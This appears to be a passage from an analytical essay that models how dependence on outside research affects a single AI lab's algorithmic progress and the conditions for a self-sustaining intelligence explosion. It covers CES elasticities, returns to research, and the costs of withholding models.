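One way to repair the formula is to count the outside knowledge the leader already has, instead of what arrives each month. A cut-off then stops that knowledge from growing but doesn't remove it, so the speed stays at about 4.0 at first. The leader falls behind only as the old knowledge becomes less useful.

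A more flexible repair is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, which can sit anywhere between addition and multiplication. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one to combine research compute with cognitive labour. With own and outside research in their place, it becomes:

research input = [(1 − s) × own^q + s × outside^q]^(1/q), where q = (σ − 1)/σ

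The elasticity σ measures how easily one kind of research replaces the other. As σ becomes very large, the formula turns into addition. At 1 it becomes multiplication, and below 1 the scarcer input is a bottleneck. With a at 10 and s at 0.4, it gives these speeds:

| Elasticity (σ) | Speed, outside work still arrives | Speed, outside work cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (addition) | 6.4 | 6.0 |
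| 2 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 1 (multiplication) | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0 |

At a σ of 2, the leader loses 1.7 from the cut-off, about four times as much as under addition. The loss in the first calculation is therefore small only because that calculation assumes the leader can replace outside work fairly easily.

When σ is 0.5, total research input can never exceed 2.5 times its old level, however fast the leader's own research becomes. Cunningham and colleagues describe a mechanism that could produce this ceiling. Suppose training needs two processes, each of which uses half the compute, and the leader's AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the other would still use as much as before, so overall efficiency could at most double. They call the result a growth spurt. If only outsiders know how to improve the second process, the leader has to wait for them.

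The limit on research output is lower if outsiders don't know what the leader needs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as many tasks that all have to be done, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61 between them. As AI takes over some tasks, people move to the rest. If AI could do 60 per cent of the tasks and had unlimited computing power, research output could rise to about 10.5 times its original level, or about 4.2 times if nobody moved. A secretive leader can reassign its own staff, but it can't direct outsiders to the remaining problems without revealing them.

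No one seems to have measured σ for own and outside research. The wartime evidence suggests that each makes the other more productive, but it is too imprecise to give a number. Estimating σ is hard even for compute and labour, which have prices. Whitfill and Wu looked at how four labs changed their mix of chips and staff between 2014 and 2024 as wages rose relative to the price of compute. From 27 yearly observations, they estimated a σ of about 2.6 when they counted raw compute, but close to zero when they counted how many experiments at the scale of the largest models a lab could run. Their method would not work for published papers, because papers have no price to compare with a researcher's salary.

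### Whether progress keeps accelerating

So far the leader's research has run at a constant speed. In a software-only takeoff, that speed changes as algorithmic efficiency, A, rises. If A starts at 1 and own and outside research add, the idea production function becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × [a × (1 − s) × A + s]^λ × A^(−β)

As A grows, the leader's own term grows and the outside term stays constant. The outside term soon becomes too small to matter, so in the long run progress accelerates if r is above 1, as in a pooled model. Ord finds more generally that adding a small constant to such equations does not usually change the kind of growth they produce.

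Outside research can still delay the acceleration. The growth rate rises at a given moment only if r times the leader's own share of research input is above 1. When a is 10 and s is 0.4, that share is already 94 per cent, so progress accelerates immediately if r is 1.2. If r is 1.05, progress slows very slightly at first and starts to accelerate once efficiency has risen by a third.

Multiplication gives a very different result. If outside research stays fixed, then:

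growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ(1 − s) − β)

Progress accelerates only if λ(1 − s) is larger than β, or equivalently if r(1 − s) is above 1. Whitfill and Wu derive a condition of the same form for σ = 1, with a fixed stock of compute in place of outside research. At Forethought's median r of 1.2, any s above one sixth prevents a self-sustaining acceleration. The entire defensible range for a leading lab, 0.2 to 0.6, is above that limit.

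The leader would still get a large burst of progress. With r = 1.2, s = 0.4 and λ = 1, it would start at four times its old pace and lose about 15 per cent of its speed with each doubling of efficiency. Efficiency would double eight or nine times before progress fell back to the old pace. At the old pace of nine months per doubling, the same gains would take more than six years.

After that, the leader's rate of progress would depend on how fast outside research grew. Its efficiency would eventually double about 1.7 times for every doubling of outside research. When the leader and everyone else grow together without automation, the same r gives 1.2 doublings for each doubling of research. Under these assumptions, full automation at one lab would make its long-run progress only about 40 per cent faster.

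If σ is above 1, the leader's own research eventually dominates and the condition is again r above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of outside research limits the total, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if it would do so with a constant amount of research, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### How many forecasts would still accelerate

Published estimates of r are close enough to 1 for the multiplicative condition to make a large difference. Tadepalli collects central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models, and arrives at 1.07. If outside research multiplies, an r of 1.07 allows acceleration only when s is below 0.07. An r of 1.26 raises the limit to 0.21, and an r of 1.89 raises it to 0.47. Only the language-model estimate would still allow acceleration at an s of 0.4, and its range runs from 1.07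 to 3.21.

These are single estimates, and the uncertainty around them matters as much. Forethought draws r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, so r is as likely to be below 1.2 as above it. Tadepalli separates two returns to research: how quickly AI becomes more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, and how quickly it takes over tasks that still need people. Progress accelerates only if both are above 1, because the lower one eventually limits it. Progress accelerated in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with different inputs.

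If outside research enters as a multiplier, both returns must be multiplied by 1 − s. The table shows how often each set of assumptions would still lead to acceleration. The Tadepalli figures for s above zero are approximate because they come from a curve fitted to the published range of results.

| Outside share (s) | Forethought's range of r | Tadepalli's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled) | 58% | 49% |
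| 0.2 | 48% | about 29% |
| 0.4 | 35% | about 10% |
| 0.6 | 17% | about 1% |

These percentages show how sensitive the result is to an input that neither model contains. They are not probabilities of a takeoff, and Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent that way.

The adjustment probably lowers the second set of figures too much. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that measures based only on a lab's own staff and compute leave out external research. Tadepalli uses such a measure, and assumes that research input grew about 2.3-fold a year, in line with staff at frontier labs. If outside research grew by only 20 per cent a year, the lab's true research input grew more slowly than its staff, and the return on it was higher than 1.07. Counting both kinds of research, with s at 0.4, gives an r of about 1.56.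 Multiplying that by 0.6 gives 0.94, compared with 0.64 if outside research had grown as fast as the lab's own.

In the extreme case where outside research did not grow at all, the two corrections cancel and the original 1.07 is already right for a single lab. The correction applies more fully to Forethought's estimate, which starts from the number of researchers in the whole field of computer vision.

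### The revised threshold for today's labs

The same adjustment raises the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, which is a 15 per cent gain in research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their model combines researchers, AI labour and experimental compute into a single measure of research effort, so outside research can be added as another component.

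Suppose 60 per cent of the measured return to research comes from the lab's own work. A 1 per cent rise in its own productivity then raises its total research input by only 0.6 per cent. The condition becomes:

productivity gain needed per point = 1 / (1 × 0.6 × 6.5) = about 26 per cent

The 1 is their estimate of the return to research, and the 6.5 is how strongly capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency. The threshold is 19 per cent with an s of 0.2 and 38 per cent with an s of 0.6. At the gain they inferred from engineers' reports, about 9 per cent per point, the feedback loop had at most 0.56 of the strength it needed. For a lab speeding up alone, that limit drops to 0.34.

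This matters most for the fastest estimates of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the original threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. But if the outside share, s, is 0.4, the threshold for a single lab is 12 per cent, and the loop is again too weak. An outside share of only about 0.15 is enough to make the loop too weak to sustain itself.

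The 26 per cent threshold is at the high end because it assumes that outside research grew as fast as the labs' own. If outside research only doubled each year while the labs' research tripled, the threshold would be about 22 per cent, and if outside research did not grow at all, it would stay at 15 per cent. The 26 per cent figure applies to a lab that pulls away from the rest, not to the labs in 2026, when several were speeding up together.

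How long the higher threshold would last also depends on σ. If the leader's own research and outside research add, a tenfold speed-up raises the leader's own share to 94 per cent and brings the threshold back down to about 16 per cent. The need for outside research would then hold back the start of a takeoff but gradually stop mattering. If they multiply, the threshold stays at 26 per cent unless s changes. But s could fall if the leader's AI learned to do the kinds of work that outsiders used to supply. With an r of 1.2, the leader would need to cut s from 0.4 to below one sixth to sustain an acceleration.

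### What the leader gives up by withholding its models

A leader that releases its best models also speeds up the people whose work it reads. If the models make outside research b times faster, and the two kinds of research add, the leader's speed is:

speed = a × (1 − s) + b × s

With b at 3, the speed is 7.2 instead of 6.4, and five years' worth of progress takes 8.3 months instead of 9.4, so secrecy delays the leader by about a month. If the contributions of the two kinds of research multiply, the speed is a^(1 − s) × b^s, and the same release shortens the time from 15 months to under 10. When b equals a, outsiders speed up as much as the leader, and both formulas give the pooled speed of 10. A pooled model therefore describes a leader that shares its AI with everyone, provided they have the chips to use it as well as the leader does.

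The leader forgoes less by withholding its model if rivals release good ones. If rivals' models already make outside research twice as fast, the leader's release would raise b only from 2 to 3, and under addition the leader would gain 0.4 instead of 0.8. Outsiders would also learn less from departing staff than they do now. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that AI researchers, unlike human ones, presumably won't leave to start a competitor.

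The formula also ignores how long openness takes to benefit the leader. Ord calls the time for one trip around a feedback loop its generation time, and shows that growth cannot become infinitely fast unless that time shrinks towards zero. The leader's internal loop could become quite short, but the loop through outsiders is harder to shorten. Outsiders have to get the model, do the research and publish it, and the leader then has to test the result and train a new model with it. Muon took about nine months to spread, so help from outsiders might complete the loop once in a ten-month takeoff. Under addition, openness seems to save about a month, but the help could easily arrive too late to save that time.

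Under multiplication the leader has a stronger reason to share, but speeding up outsiders threefold also brings its rivals closer. A leader that cares mainly about staying ahead might accept a slower takeoff in exchange for a larger lead.

### Which assumption matters most

The answer in months depends most on a. With an s of 0.4 and simple addition, five years' worth of progress takes 37 months if a is 2, the low end of Forethought's range, and about three months if a is 32, the high end. But a is just as uncertain in a pooled model, so this spread is little guide to the error that comes from pooling.

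The size of that error depends most on σ. When a is 10 and s is 0.4, the pooled model understates the time by a factor of 1.6 under addition, 2.5 under multiplication and 4.6 when σ is 0.5. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.6 under addition increases the factor only from 1.2 to 2.2. Whether new papers keep arriving matters least under addition, where a complete cut-off adds less than three weeks to the 9.4 months. σ also determines whether the leader's progress can sustain an acceleration.

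Assuming that λ is 1 may overstate the error. Forethought uses a λ of 0.6 to allow for duplicated effort. Research input would then have to rise about 46-fold to reach a pooled speed of 10, and a leader speeding up alone would reach 7.4 under addition instead of 6.4. Losing part of a very large research effort slows progress less when much of that effort was duplicated. The leader's speed under multiplication would still be 4.0. A low λ could also restrict the takeoff much more directly. Epoch AI sketches one case in which limits on parallel work slow the takeoff and another in which they prevent it.

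No published estimate of the single-lab slowdown seems to exist. Whitfill and Wu come close in one respect, by writing a separate equation for each firm, but in those equations a firm's algorithms improve only through its own labour and compute, so no lab benefits from another's papers.

The nearest earlier discussion concerns Bostrom's crossover, after which an AI does most of the work of improving itself. *Superintelligence 6*, a post on LessWrong about his book, objects that a project would have to "rival the world in producing useful inputs for it", and asks for a quantitative sense of where the crossover lies. Under addition, AI's contribution is larger than that of the leader's human staff and all outsiders combined when:

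a > 1 + 1/(1 − s)

For a leading lab with an s of 0.4, that happens at a speed-up of about 2.7, well below Forethought's median. A small project that gets 95 per cent of its useful research from outside would need AI to speed up its own work 21-fold.
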